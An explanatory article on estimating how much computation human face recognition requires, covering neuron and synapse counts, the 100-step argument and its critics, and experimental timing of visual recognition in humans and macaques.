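# Estimating the Computation Behind Human Perception from Neuron Counts, Signal Speeds and Operations per Second

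## The quantities that go into an estimate

Estimates of the computation behind human perception quantify the work the brain does to turn light or sound into something a person recognises. People make these estimates by multiplying the number of connections between nerve cells that take part, how often those connections carry a signal, and how long the task lasts. They have used the results to judge how powerful a computer must be to match a human brain and to forecast when such computers would exist.

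A common example is recognising a face, which a person does in a fraction of a second with nerve cells that are very slow by the standards of electronics. A nerve cell's electrical pulse lasts about a millisecond, while a one-gigahertz processor completes a cycle in a nanosecond, a millionth of that time. The slowness of nerve cells limits how many steps can happen one after another while the person recognises the face. It does not limit the total number of operations in the same way, because billions of cells can work at once.

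### From the eye to the cortex

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branching extensions called dendrites collect input from other cells, and a single long fibre, the axon, carries output away. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes how neurons signal each other. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron. The expected size of that change is the synapse's weight. The probability that a spike triggers release ranges from less than 0.1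 at some release sites to more than 0.9 at others. Most estimates count synaptic events, where one event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not it triggers release.

For a face, the chain begins with light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. They respond with graded changes of voltage, not spikes, and pass signals through intermediate cells to the retina's output neurons, the ganglion cells. These fire spikes, and their axons form the optic nerve. Most of those axons run to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain, whose neurons send axons to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. From there signals spread through further visual areas towards the temporal lobe, where some patches of cortex respond more strongly to faces than to other objects.

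Estimates use both firing rate and conduction speed, which are easy to confuse. Firing rate is the number of spikes a neuron sends per second, in hertz (Hz), and it affects how many synaptic events occur. Conduction speed is how fast each spike travels, and it affects how long a step takes. It ranges from roughly 1 metre per second in the thinnest fibres to about 100 in the thickest, which have a fatty insulating sheath. At 10 metres per second, a spike covers 10 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, whether the neuron fires once or fifty times a second.

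### How many neurons

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) places about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the skull that helps coordinate movement. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons. The later stages of seeing a face take place mainly in the cortex, so an estimate for those stages that uses 86 billion neurons overstates the relevant number about fivefold, even if the whole cortex is counted.

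Textbooks long gave the number of neurons in the human brain as 100 billion, usually without a reference. When Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists about the number in 2007, most believed that someone had established it, but none could name the original source.

Herculano-Houzel and Lent had by then developed a way to count neurons without extrapolating from a few slices, which is risky because neurons are packed more densely in some places than in others. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study of carnivores that uses the same method, describes the procedure. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent, which frees the cell nuclei, and shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. They stain the nuclei and count those in small samples under a microscope, then find what fraction carry NeuN, a protein that marks nearly all types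 of neuron. Each neuron has one nucleus, so multiplying the total number of nuclei by that fraction gives the number of neurons.

*Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (2009) reported that the human brain has 86.1 billion neurons, plus or minus 8.1 billion. The Oxford mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that this average comes from the brains of four men, and that such a small sample is compatible with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another group applied the same method to five elderly women and found between 62 and 72 billion. Goriely found no satisfactory explanation for the gap. Counts for the cortex alone vary more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages are 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. This disagreement matters to anatomists, but a factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties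 in an estimate of computation.

### How many synapses

Synapse counts affect the estimate more than neuron counts do, and they are less reliable. Carlsmith gives the range found in most sources, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. A synapse is 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see it, and it starts to decay soon after death. Researchers can't count synapses by dissolving the tissue, because the detergent breaks up the membranes that form them.

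Researchers have to estimate the number of synapses from samples. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion, or 1.64 × 10¹⁴, with a standard deviation of 17% between brains. The researchers counted the synapses in small blocks from the brains of five young men and multiplied the density by the volume of the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cerebral cortex. To check whether decay had affected the count, they left the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days under the conditions in which human bodies are normally kept. Synapse density fell by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. Five animals are a small sample, but a 3.9% loss would hardly change the total.

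Synapse density is a bigger problem. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues mapped about one cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Their software detected about 150 million synapses. Manual checks showed that it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses, which push the receiving neuron towards firing, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which hold it back. It had also reported some synapses that did not exist and misclassified others. Correcting for these errors changed the mix of synapses much more than the total, which the team estimated at 153 million. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million per cubic millimetre, which would give a total more than four times as high for the same volume of cortex.

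*Scale of the Human Brain* (2015), a reference page from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, reports no convincing estimate of synapse density outside the cortex. It instead extrapolates from the neocortex, which takes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. If the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex; if it is proportional to energy use, the whole brain has about 2.3 times as many. With 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex, the whole brain would have 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴.

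Some of the higher estimates of the brain's synapse count seem to come from a mistake about averages. AI Impacts traced one of them, 7 × 10¹⁴, to a Wikipedia article that applied the neocortex's figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron to all 100 billion neurons in the brain. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each, although a Purkinje cell there can have 200,000. The lower half of the range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ therefore has better support than the upper half. For vision, the cortical count matters most, and that is the part researchers have measured.

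### Operations, depth and width

Computer scientists often measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). A computer stores a floating-point number as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a tenth of a second performs 10¹⁴ FLOP.

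A small artificial neural network shows how the counting works. It has three inputs, two middle units and one output unit. Every input connects to both middle units, and both middle units connect to the output, which makes eight connections. Suppose the inputs are 0.5, 1 and 0.2, and one middle unit has the weights 2, −1 and 5. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, which gives 1, −1 and 1, and adds these products to a starting value of 0.1, which gives 1.1. That is three multiplications and three additions, or 6 FLOP. The other middle unit needs 6 as well. The output unit has only two incoming connections and needs 4. The total is 16 FLOP, two for each connection. (Real networks also apply a simple function to each sum, at a small extra cost.)

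The middle units can run in parallel, but the output unit cannot start until they have all finished. If each layer counts as one serial step, the network has a depth of two. Its width, the number of operations done in parallel in each step, is 12 in the middle layer and 4 at the output. A finer count would separate the multiplications from the additions that depend on them, giving a greater depth for the same 16 FLOP.

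Depth and total computation can vary independently. With a thousand more middle units, the network would need 8,016 FLOP and still have a depth of two. Eight units in a chain, each with one incoming connection, would need the original 16 FLOP but have a depth of eight. A brain that recognises a face in few steps may therefore be doing a lot of computation or very little.

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks, so the estimates don't assume that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares this to studying an old steel bridge to work out how many bricks would do the same job. A good answer gives a number of bricks that is enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer.

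### What "recognising a face" means

The phrase covers three tasks. Detecting a face means deciding that one is present. Categorising an image means assigning it to a class such as face, animal or car. Identifying a person means deciding whose face it is.

Detection requires one yes-or-no answer. Identifying one of a thousand acquaintances requires as much information as ten such answers, which can distinguish 1,024 cases. The amount of information in an answer does not measure the computation needed to produce it, but identification is also a harder kind of task. All faces share the same layout of eyes, nose and mouth, so the viewer has to use small differences between people while ignoring the large differences that lighting, angle and age make to the same person's face.

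People making these estimates often substitute one task for another. For example, they might use the time people need to say whether a photograph contains an animal as the time they need to recognise a friend. If recognising a friend takes longer, the estimated depth and total will both be too low. Comparisons with machines can involve the same mistake, such as comparing a camera's face detector, which needs little computation, with a person's ability to name everyone in the picture.

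### The two formulas

Nearly all the estimates that start from neurons and synapses fit one of two templates:

depth = task time ÷ step time

total operations = synapses engaged × firing rate × task time × operations per synaptic event

Task time runs from the appearance of the image to the response. Step time is how long one stage takes to receive its input and pass on a result, including the time the spike takes to travel along the axon. The synapses engaged are those on the neurons that take part in the task. Nobody has counted them directly, so estimators usually assume some share of the cortex. The firing rate is an average over the neurons that feed those synapses, and published averages for the brain differ by a factor of ten or more. The average can also mislead because, according to *More than MACs* (2025), firing rates across the brain follow a log-normal distribution, in which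 a minority of neurons fire far more often than the rest. The neurons that process a face may well be in that minority.

The cubic millimetre of cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped contains about 1.5 × 10⁸ synapses. If we assume a firing rate of 1 Hz and a task time of 0.2 seconds, both round numbers, those synapses produce 3 × 10⁷ synaptic events, or 30 million operations at one operation per event. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, the depth is 20 steps and the average width is 1.5 million operations per step. The step time affects the depth but not the total, the number of synapses affects the total but not the depth, and the task time affects both.

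People give the results in powers of ten because the inputs are no more precise than that. For the whole brain, Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and gets 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. Each input spans a factor of ten, so the result spans a factor of a hundred. If three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27, but independent errors partly cancel, and the combined error is typically nearer a factor of seven. Even that error is large enough to make the difference between 86 and 100 billion neurons negligible, and an answer of 10¹⁴ usually means something between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴.

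## The argument that recognition takes at most a hundred steps

The 100-step rule says that people perform simple acts of perception in a chain of about a hundred neural steps or fewer. This figure comes from the formula for depth, task time divided by step time. Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, used the rule in the 1980s to argue that the brain cannot work like a conventional computer.

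### The premises and their history

*Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) starts from the observation that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so half a second allows about a hundred steps.

The division also depends on the assumption that one neuron's response is the smallest useful step. If parts of a neuron did useful work faster than the whole neuron responds, a chain of a hundred neurons could contain more than a hundred steps.

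The figure of 100 is a rough estimate. At 5 milliseconds per step, half a second (500 milliseconds) allows 100 steps and 200 milliseconds allows 40. At 2 milliseconds per step, half a second allows 250. The half-second also includes the time the eye takes to respond to light and the time the person takes to speak or press a button, which leaves fewer steps for recognition itself.

Feldman and Dana Ballard published the argument in 1982, in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*. It became a standard argument among connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units that pass signals to each other. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, summarized it by noting that human reactions in many tasks take a few hundred milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. The psychologist David Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, used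 the argument as a test for theories, saying that a good explanation of perception or of understanding a sentence should need no more than about a hundred elementary operations in sequence.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, both opponents of connectionism, also repeated the calculation in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), to attack the conclusions that connectionists drew from it.

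*On Intelligence* (Hawkins and Blakeslee, 2004) later brought the rule to a wider audience. In its example, a person looks at a photograph and presses a button if it shows a cat, which takes half a second or less. Hawkins and Blakeslee assume that a neuron needs 5 milliseconds to combine its inputs, fire and reset, so the signal passes through at most 100 neurons in a row between the eye and the button.

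| Source | Time for the task | Time per neuron | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | about half a second | a few milliseconds | about 100 |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn | often well under a second | tens of milliseconds | about 100 |
| Rumelhart | about a second or less | milliseconds | about 100 |
| Hawkins and Blakeslee | half a second or less | 5 milliseconds | at most 100 |

The inputs vary more than the answer does. At 20 milliseconds per neuron, half a second allows only 25 steps, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's inputs don't really lead to 100. These authors all repeated the figure of 100 from one rough calculation, so it should not count as four separate measurements.

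In the blog post *Cached Thoughts*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) introduces the hundred-step rule with firing rates instead, saying that most neurons fire 10 to 20 times per second and none much above 200. But a firing rate doesn't determine how long each step takes, because a signal can pass along a chain of neurons that each fire once, regardless of how soon each fires again.

### What the rule excludes

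A conventional computer keeps its program and data in a memory that does nothing until the processor reads it. The processor fetches and carries out one instruction at a time. Feldman argued that a brain with this design would be "too slow by many orders of magnitude".

In 1987, according to Feldman and colleagues, the best AI programs for naming pictures or recognising words needed millions of steps. If neurons carried out one million instructions in sequence at 5 milliseconds each, naming a picture would take 83 minutes. With the billions of steps that Hawkins assumes for the cat photograph, recognition would take at least 58 days. A single computer instruction would probably take a chain of several neurons, which would make both times longer. Rumelhart accepts that someone could build a serial computer out of neuron-like units, but it would exceed the 100-step limit on all but the simplest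 tasks.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube in which either of two corners can appear nearer to the viewer. People who stare at it see it flip from one reading to the other in less than a second. Their network for the cube has 26 units and 138 links, and the units stand for possible readings of the corners, the lines and the whole cube. Compatible units strengthen each other and conflicting units weaken each other. Because this happens across the network at once, it settles on a consistent reading without checking the combinations one by one.

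Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the rule "excludes nothing" and that connectionists were inferring too much from it. They held that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, which combine much as words do in a sentence, and they thought the speed of neurons had no bearing on whether this was true. Their example was the VAX, a computer of the time. Most VAX programs ran one step at a time, although electrical activity took place throughout almost the whole machine at once. They argued that a brain could likewise manipulate symbols using hardware very different from a computer's, and that it could carry out many symbolic operations in parallel.

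That conclusion is too strong. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves accept that the rule excludes the idea that the brain runs its operations the way an electronic computer does, though they consider that idea absurd anyway. The rule also excludes any theory, symbolic or not, in which recognising a picture takes thousands of operations in sequence, provided that each operation requires a neuron to fire. Their better objection is that firing may not be the right event to count, because neurons also interact locally without firing and chemical processes in the dendrites run at many different speeds.

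### What the rule leaves open

The rule limits depth but not width. Suppose two computations each take 100 steps of 5 milliseconds. In the narrow one, a single unit performs one operation per step and passes the result to the next unit. In the wide one, a billion units each perform one operation per step.

| | Narrow computation | Wide computation |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 100 steps | 100 steps |
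| Width | 1 operation | 10⁹ operations |
| Time | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Total | 100 operations | 10¹¹ operations |
| Rate | 200 operations per second | 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second |

Both computations satisfy the rule, but one uses a billion times as many operations as the other. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he writes that "you can be as parallel as you like" within the hundred steps.

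A chain of 100 steps needs at least 100 operations. Assuming that each of the roughly 1.64 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex performs one operation per step gives an upper limit of 1.64 × 10¹⁶ operations. The rule therefore allows totals that span 14 orders of magnitude.

A short chain may even be a reason to expect many operations in each step. If a task requires a million operations by any method, a brain that finishes it in 100 steps must average 10,000 operations per step. But the brain may have a method that needs far fewer operations than the programs of 1987 did, so their operation counts can't be used to determine how many it performs in each step.

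### Feldman's argument from the number of neurons

Feldman combined the rule with a second argument, which limits how far a brain can replace serial steps with extra neurons. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose the brain detected straight lines by giving every pair of points on the retina its own unit, which would respond when a line joined them. All the units could work at once, so detection would take very few serial steps. However, it would need a million times a million, or 10¹², units, and Feldman assumed that the brain has only 10¹¹ neurons.

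His figure counts each pair twice, once in each direction. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ different pairs, still five times the number of neurons he assumed and about six times the modern figure of 86 billion. Checking the pairs one at a time would not work either, because at 5 milliseconds per pair it would take 79 years.

The margin is small enough that a different design could get around the argument. Five billion units that each checked 100 pairs in turn would cover every pair within 100 steps, although the brain would need some way to switch each unit from one pair to the next. A single neuron's dendrites might also contain several independent units, and ten per neuron would be enough to cover all the pairs. The argument is much stronger for larger groups. A million points form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three, over a million times the number of neurons Feldman assumed.

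Feldman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other schemes, such as a separate unit for every object at every position in the visual field. The brain therefore has to share units between many possible images. Sharing can greatly reduce the number of units needed. Feldman notes that a group of 100 units, each either on or off, can form 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. A million such groups would use only a thousandth of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons.

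### Whether a short chain means retrieval from memory

Hawkins also argues that if the brain does in 100 steps what takes a computer billions, it must be retrieving the answer from memory instead of computing it.

Hawkins uses an analogy to reject the objection that the brain is a parallel computer. Someone has to carry a hundred stone blocks across a desert a million steps wide, one block at a time. A hundred workers would finish the job a hundred times sooner, but each would still have to walk a million steps, and a thousand workers would be no faster. For the same reason, he says, no parallel computer of any size could solve a difficult problem in 100 steps.

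Extra workers cannot shorten the walk across the desert, but they can shorten the chain of steps in many calculations. A person who adds up 1,024 numbers one after another needs 1,023 additions in a row. A team of 512 people can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. The team still does 1,023 additions, but the number of steps in a row has fallen by a factor of about a hundred. Hawkins needed to prove that recognising a cat, like crossing the desert, cannot be shortened by dividing up the work, but the analogy assumes this.

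His comparison also mixes depth with total operations, because he counts the longest chain of neurons for the brain but every instruction for an ordinary computer. A computer with few processors may have to run billions of instructions one after another, even if the calculation itself has little depth.

Artificial neural networks have since provided a direct test. Hawkins described the cat task as difficult or impossible for the computers of his day. Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same facts about neurons in an interview with David Beyer for O'Reilly, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. He reasoned that if people with slow neurons can recognise things in a fraction of a second, a large artificial network should be able to do it in a small number of massively parallel steps. He expected 10 or 15 layers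 to be enough to basically solve vision. He explained the figure of 10 layers on the Lex Fridman Podcast by saying that a person can recognise an object in about 100 milliseconds, during which a neuron can fire only about 10 times.

Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky set out to demonstrate this, and their networks performed much better than any others at the time. By the time of the O'Reilly interview, the best vision networks had 25 layers or more. In 2015 a Microsoft team won the main image-recognition contest with networks of up to 152 layers. A typical language model has a similar depth of about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications in sequence, according to the blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

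Treating one layer as one step is reasonable when comparing with neurons, since a neuron also combines thousands of inputs at once. Hawkins's claim still fails if each round of arithmetic counts as a step. A unit with 1,000 inputs needs one round of multiplications and ten rounds of pairwise additions, so 15 such layers take about 165 steps, which is more than 100 but far fewer than a billion.

These networks show that a calculation with few sequential steps can recognise images, but not that the brain uses the same calculation. The speed of human vision also did not guarantee that Sutskever's plan would work, because it did not indicate how wide the network had to be or whether training could find the right weights.

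Hawkins could reply that these networks are memory systems in his sense. A network can recognise a cat quickly because people have already trained it on many pictures, and its weights store the results. Rumelhart writes that the long-term knowledge in connectionist models is in the connections, so it is part of the processor and not in a separate store. Hawkins likewise writes that the neurons themselves constitute the memory. Yudkowsky reaches a similar view by imagining how someone would program a hundred billion very slow processors. The programmer would save results and look them up wherever possible, and Yudkowsky guesses that most human thinking works the same way.

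Some evidence also suggests that neurons could retrieve memories fast enough. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) analysed a model of an associative memory, a network that can recall a stored pattern from part of it. The model's neurons send signals back to one another, and the analysis suggested that this feedback need not be too slow for rapid face recognition.

The reply makes "memory" a fair description of a trained network, but it does not support Hawkins's statement that the cortex "isn't a computer at all". An artificial network has to multiply and add across its connections to retrieve anything. It also cannot store a separate answer for every possible picture. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, far more than the brain has synapses. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg criticised a similar proposal for AI systems that would look up what to do in a table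 of all possible situations. He argued that it was a bad idea even if working out the entries in advance took no effort.

Hawkins thinks the cortex stores patterns in an invariant form instead of in such a table. This form stays the same when the cat moves or the light changes. But the brain still has to derive it from the light on the retina, and this is much of the work of recognition.

Sutskever's *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* gives an example that is even harder to describe as retrieval. He trained a small network to sort lists of ten six-bit numbers. There are 2⁶⁰ such lists, or about 10¹⁸, so the training could have included only a tiny fraction of them. To sort the rest, the network had to learn a procedure that also worked on new lists.

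Hawkins makes a stronger point when he stresses how much of the work happens in advance. A person spends years learning to recognise cats and faces, and each later act of recognition relies on the resulting changes in the brain. An estimate for a single act leaves out the computation involved in that learning, just as an estimate for running a trained network leaves out the computation used to train it.

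## How long it takes to recognise a face

The half-second in the 100-step argument includes the time a person takes to speak or press a button. To time the visual part alone, researchers have recorded electrical signals from the scalp, measured very fast eye movements and monitored single neurons in monkeys. Most of their results fall between 80 and 170 milliseconds, and much of the spread comes from differences in task and species.

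### Spotting an animal in a flashed photograph

In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed people photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, too short a time for the eyes to move to a second point in the picture. The subjects had to respond by hand only if the photograph contained an animal. They were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds.

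Electrodes on the scalp recorded voltages during the task. The signal from a single trial is too noisy to interpret, so researchers average many trials of the same kind. About 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, the average voltage at the front of the head became more negative for photographs without an animal than for photographs with one. The brain can't respond differently to the two kinds of photograph until it has begun to tell them apart, so Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the visual processing takes less than 150 milliseconds.

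*The power of the feed-forward sweep* discusses the worry that, with this method, averages over hundreds of trials can differ just because the photographs do. Animal pictures might contain more fur and grass, for example. To check, experimenters asked people to look for animals in some blocks of trials and vehicles in others, so that the same photographs were targets in one block and non-targets in the next. The signal that separated targets from non-targets began at the same latency for both categories, which physical differences between the pictures can't easily explain.

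A stronger objection is that recognition may not be complete at 150 milliseconds, which would make the figure too low as a task time. According to *Differential Visual Processing of Animal Images, with and without Conscious Awareness*, Johnson and Olshausen found that only a later part of the scalp signal was related to how well people performed. They attributed the earlier part to early visual processing.

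Reaction times set an upper limit on how long the visual processing takes. Researchers define the minimum reaction time as the first 10-millisecond interval in which correct responses significantly outnumber incorrect ones, because earlier responses are guesses. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* puts this minimum at about 260 milliseconds across many versions of the task. That includes the time to decide, prepare the movement and make it, so the visual processing on those trials must have taken less. Three weeks of daily practice on the same photographs did not make the fastest responses any faster.

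### Eye movements towards faces

The eyes can respond sooner than the hands. In one version of the task, two photographs appear side by side and people look towards the one that contains the target. The earliest reliable eye movements towards animals begin after 120 milliseconds. Crouzet and Thorpe (2011) noted in *Low-level cues and ultra-fast face detection* that eye movements towards faces can begin after only 100 milliseconds.

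If we assume that the command to the eye muscles takes 20 milliseconds, the visual system has only 80 milliseconds to find the face. Crouzet and Thorpe thought this might not be enough for a single forward pass. In a forward pass, signals travel from the retina through one visual area after another to the temporal lobe, without returning to an earlier area.

Crouzet and Thorpe suggested that people were using a shortcut, the image's amplitude spectrum, which records how much contrast the image has at each scale and orientation but not where. Early visual areas could extract this information without help from the temporal lobe. When Crouzet and Thorpe gave their images the same spectrum, people's performance at detecting faces changed significantly. This is consistent with the shortcut, although altering the spectrum also alters the picture in other ways.

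Campbell and Tanaka (2024), in *Fast saccades to faces during the feedforward sweep*, describe a common view that the first pass yields a coarse representation, which later processing refines. This may be enough to look left instead of right, so the 100-millisecond figure is the time it takes to detect a face, not to identify one.

### Face-selective neurons in monkeys

Recordings from inside the brain can time the response to a face without including the time needed for a movement. *Functions of the Primate Temporal Lobe Cortical Visual Areas* (Rolls, 2000) reviews two decades of recordings from macaques. Some neurons in the temporal lobe respond 2 to 20 times more strongly to faces than to gratings, simple shapes or complex objects. They typically start responding 80 to 100 milliseconds after a face appears, and they often reach 100 spikes per second.

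A single neuron responds to many faces, strongly to a few and weakly to most, so it can't identify a face by itself. Identifying one of 20 equally likely faces takes about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20), and one neuron's response supplies about 0.34 bits on average. But different neurons supply nearly independent information, so the number of faces a group can distinguish grows roughly exponentially with its size. Rolls estimates that 35 neurons could distinguish 49,152 faces with 50% accuracy. The estimate is extrapolated from experiments with far fewer faces, but it shows why a brain could identify a face by reading many neurons briefly instead of a few neurons for longer.

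In people, scalp signals that distinguish objects or faces appear after 150 to 170 milliseconds, compared with 100 milliseconds or less for neurons in the monkey temporal lobe. The recording methods differ as well as the species. An electrode next to a neuron picks up its first spikes, whereas a scalp electrode detects only the combined activity of a very large number of cells.

### Backward masking

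Neurons go on responding after a picture has gone, so the brain can work on a 20-millisecond flash for longer than 20 milliseconds. Experimenters limit this time with backward masking, in which they show a second picture, the mask, in the same place shortly after the first. Signals from the mask follow those from the first picture through the same visual areas and disrupt or replace them. A shorter gap before the mask gives each area less time to work on the first picture undisturbed.

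Neurons can respond selectively to an image even when another follows it very quickly. *Face identification using one spike per neuron* (Delorme and Thorpe, 2001) cites recordings from the primary visual cortex in which neurons still responded selectively to the orientation of a stimulus shown for 10 milliseconds before a mask. In another experiment, neurons in the temporal lobe still responded selectively to faces when pictures followed one another every 14 milliseconds.

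The pictures appeared 14 milliseconds apart, but neurons in the temporal lobe still took 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond to a face. By then, six or seven more pictures had appeared, and the earlier visual areas were presumably processing those. A signal sent back from the temporal lobe to the primary visual cortex would have met activity from a different picture. Delorme and Thorpe took this as strong evidence that the processing runs mainly forwards.

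They also argued that most neurons along the way have time for only one spike before the next stage must respond. At 100 spikes per second, spikes are 10 milliseconds apart, so a neuron can fire once or twice in 14 milliseconds. One spike is not enough to determine a firing rate. Delorme and Thorpe proposed that the receiving cell uses the order in which its inputs fire. Six neurons that fire once each can do so in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 different orders, whereas counting how many of the six have fired distinguishes only seven cases.

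Delorme and Thorpe simulated a three-layer network of 32,200 neurons in which no neuron could fire more than once and no signal went backwards. They trained it on small photographs of 40 people, 28 by 23 pixels each. It then identified 97.5% of new views correctly, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing. The faces were centred and nearly frontal, and Delorme and Thorpe did not present the network as a realistic model of the brain. The simulation shows that a single forward pass can be enough to identify a face, not just detect one, when the conditions are easy.

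Rolls disagreed about the code. In his group's recordings, firing rates carried almost all the information about which picture a monkey was seeing, and the relative timing of spikes from different neurons carried almost none. A receiving cell with many inputs also doesn't need two spikes from the same neuron to estimate a rate. A hundred neurons that each fire at 50 spikes per second send it about 50 spikes in 10 milliseconds. Brief firing is therefore compatible with either a rate code or a timing code.

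Masking also does not rule out loops within a single area, which are much shorter than the route back from the temporal lobe. Panzeri (2001) noted that response latencies leave 10 to 20 milliseconds for each processing stage, and found that local feedback between neurons can help when each cortical area has at least 15 milliseconds. There may therefore be just enough time for local feedback.

### From detecting a face to identifying it

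Finer distinctions often take longer. *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (Macé, Joubert and colleagues, 2009) found that people needed 40 to 65 milliseconds more to decide whether a photograph showed a bird, or a dog, than to decide whether it showed an animal. Most errors came from photographs of other animals. The delay disappeared when there were no other animals to reject.

The time therefore depends on the alternatives as well as on how specific the answer is. In another experiment, people's earliest responses came at about 220 milliseconds when they had to pick out a photograph they had learned from unfamiliar ones, compared with 260 milliseconds when they had to spot any animal. They could look for a distinctive patch of colour in the learned photograph. Someone who must distinguish a friend from other people has no such shortcut, because all the alternatives are faces.

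In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) followed this change from one task to the other inside the temporal lobe. In three macaques, they recorded from two face patches, one in the middle of the lobe and one nearer the front. The main experiment used pictures of 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects, each shown for 150 milliseconds while the monkey kept its eyes still. They recorded from 310 visually responsive cells in the middle patch and 153 in the front one, and just over half of them preferred faces.

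The team described each picture with 60 numbers taken from AlexNet, an artificial network trained to recognise objects. They then modelled each neuron's response as a weighted sum of those numbers:

response = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀

The f values describe the picture, and the c values are the neuron's weights. Together, the weights define the direction in which a picture has to change to make the neuron respond more strongly. If a neuron uses one fixed code for everything, its responses to faces and to other objects should give similar weights. The team calculated both sets of weights in a 20-millisecond window and moved the window through time.

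In the middle patch, the weights for objects settled by 60 milliseconds. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, the weights for faces were similar, and both sets favoured pictures that looked more like faces, which is useful for detecting a face. Activity in response to faces peaked at 93 milliseconds. At about 100 milliseconds, the weights for faces changed across the whole population in less than 20 milliseconds, and they settled at 118. The neurons reversed their preference along the main dimensions that separate faces from objects, and became sensitive to details such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin. Pictures of other objects did not trigger this change. The front patch followed a similar course somewhat later.

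The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) puts the switch in neural code at about 100 milliseconds after a face appears. Caltech's announcement mistakenly puts the whole switch within roughly 20 milliseconds of the face being seen, but that is how long the switch lasts. At 20 milliseconds, the signal has barely left the retina.

To test whether the later code was better for identification, Shi and colleagues reconstructed the faces from the neurons' activity. With many cells, another network matched reconstructions from the later activity to the right person more often than those from the earlier activity, but with only a few cells the earlier activity did better. A decoder trained on the early activity failed completely on the late activity, and vice versa.

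The monkeys only had to look at the pictures, so the experiment did not show that they needed the later code to recognise anyone. The psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort told The Transmitter that the switch might instead reflect a change in how the brain organises what it sees, or in conscious experience. Shi replied that these interpretations could describe the same event at different levels. The reconstructions support the link to identification, but a test that required monkeys to tell faces apart would be better evidence.

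The switch challenges the idea that recognition is one forward pass with fixed weights, in which each neuron combines its inputs once, in one way, and sends on the result. Here the same neurons responded to the same face with one set of weights and then, some 20 milliseconds later, with another. Shi and colleagues tested and ruled out simpler explanations, such as neurons tiring after strong activity. They think the switch comes from neighbouring neurons acting on each other, and they built a small simulated network in which mutual inhibition produced a similar reversal. The front patch switched later than the middle one, so it can't have caused the middle patch's switch. Doris Tsao, who led the research, told The Transmitter that the team still lacked "clinching evidence" that the cause was local circuits rather than signals from elsewhere.

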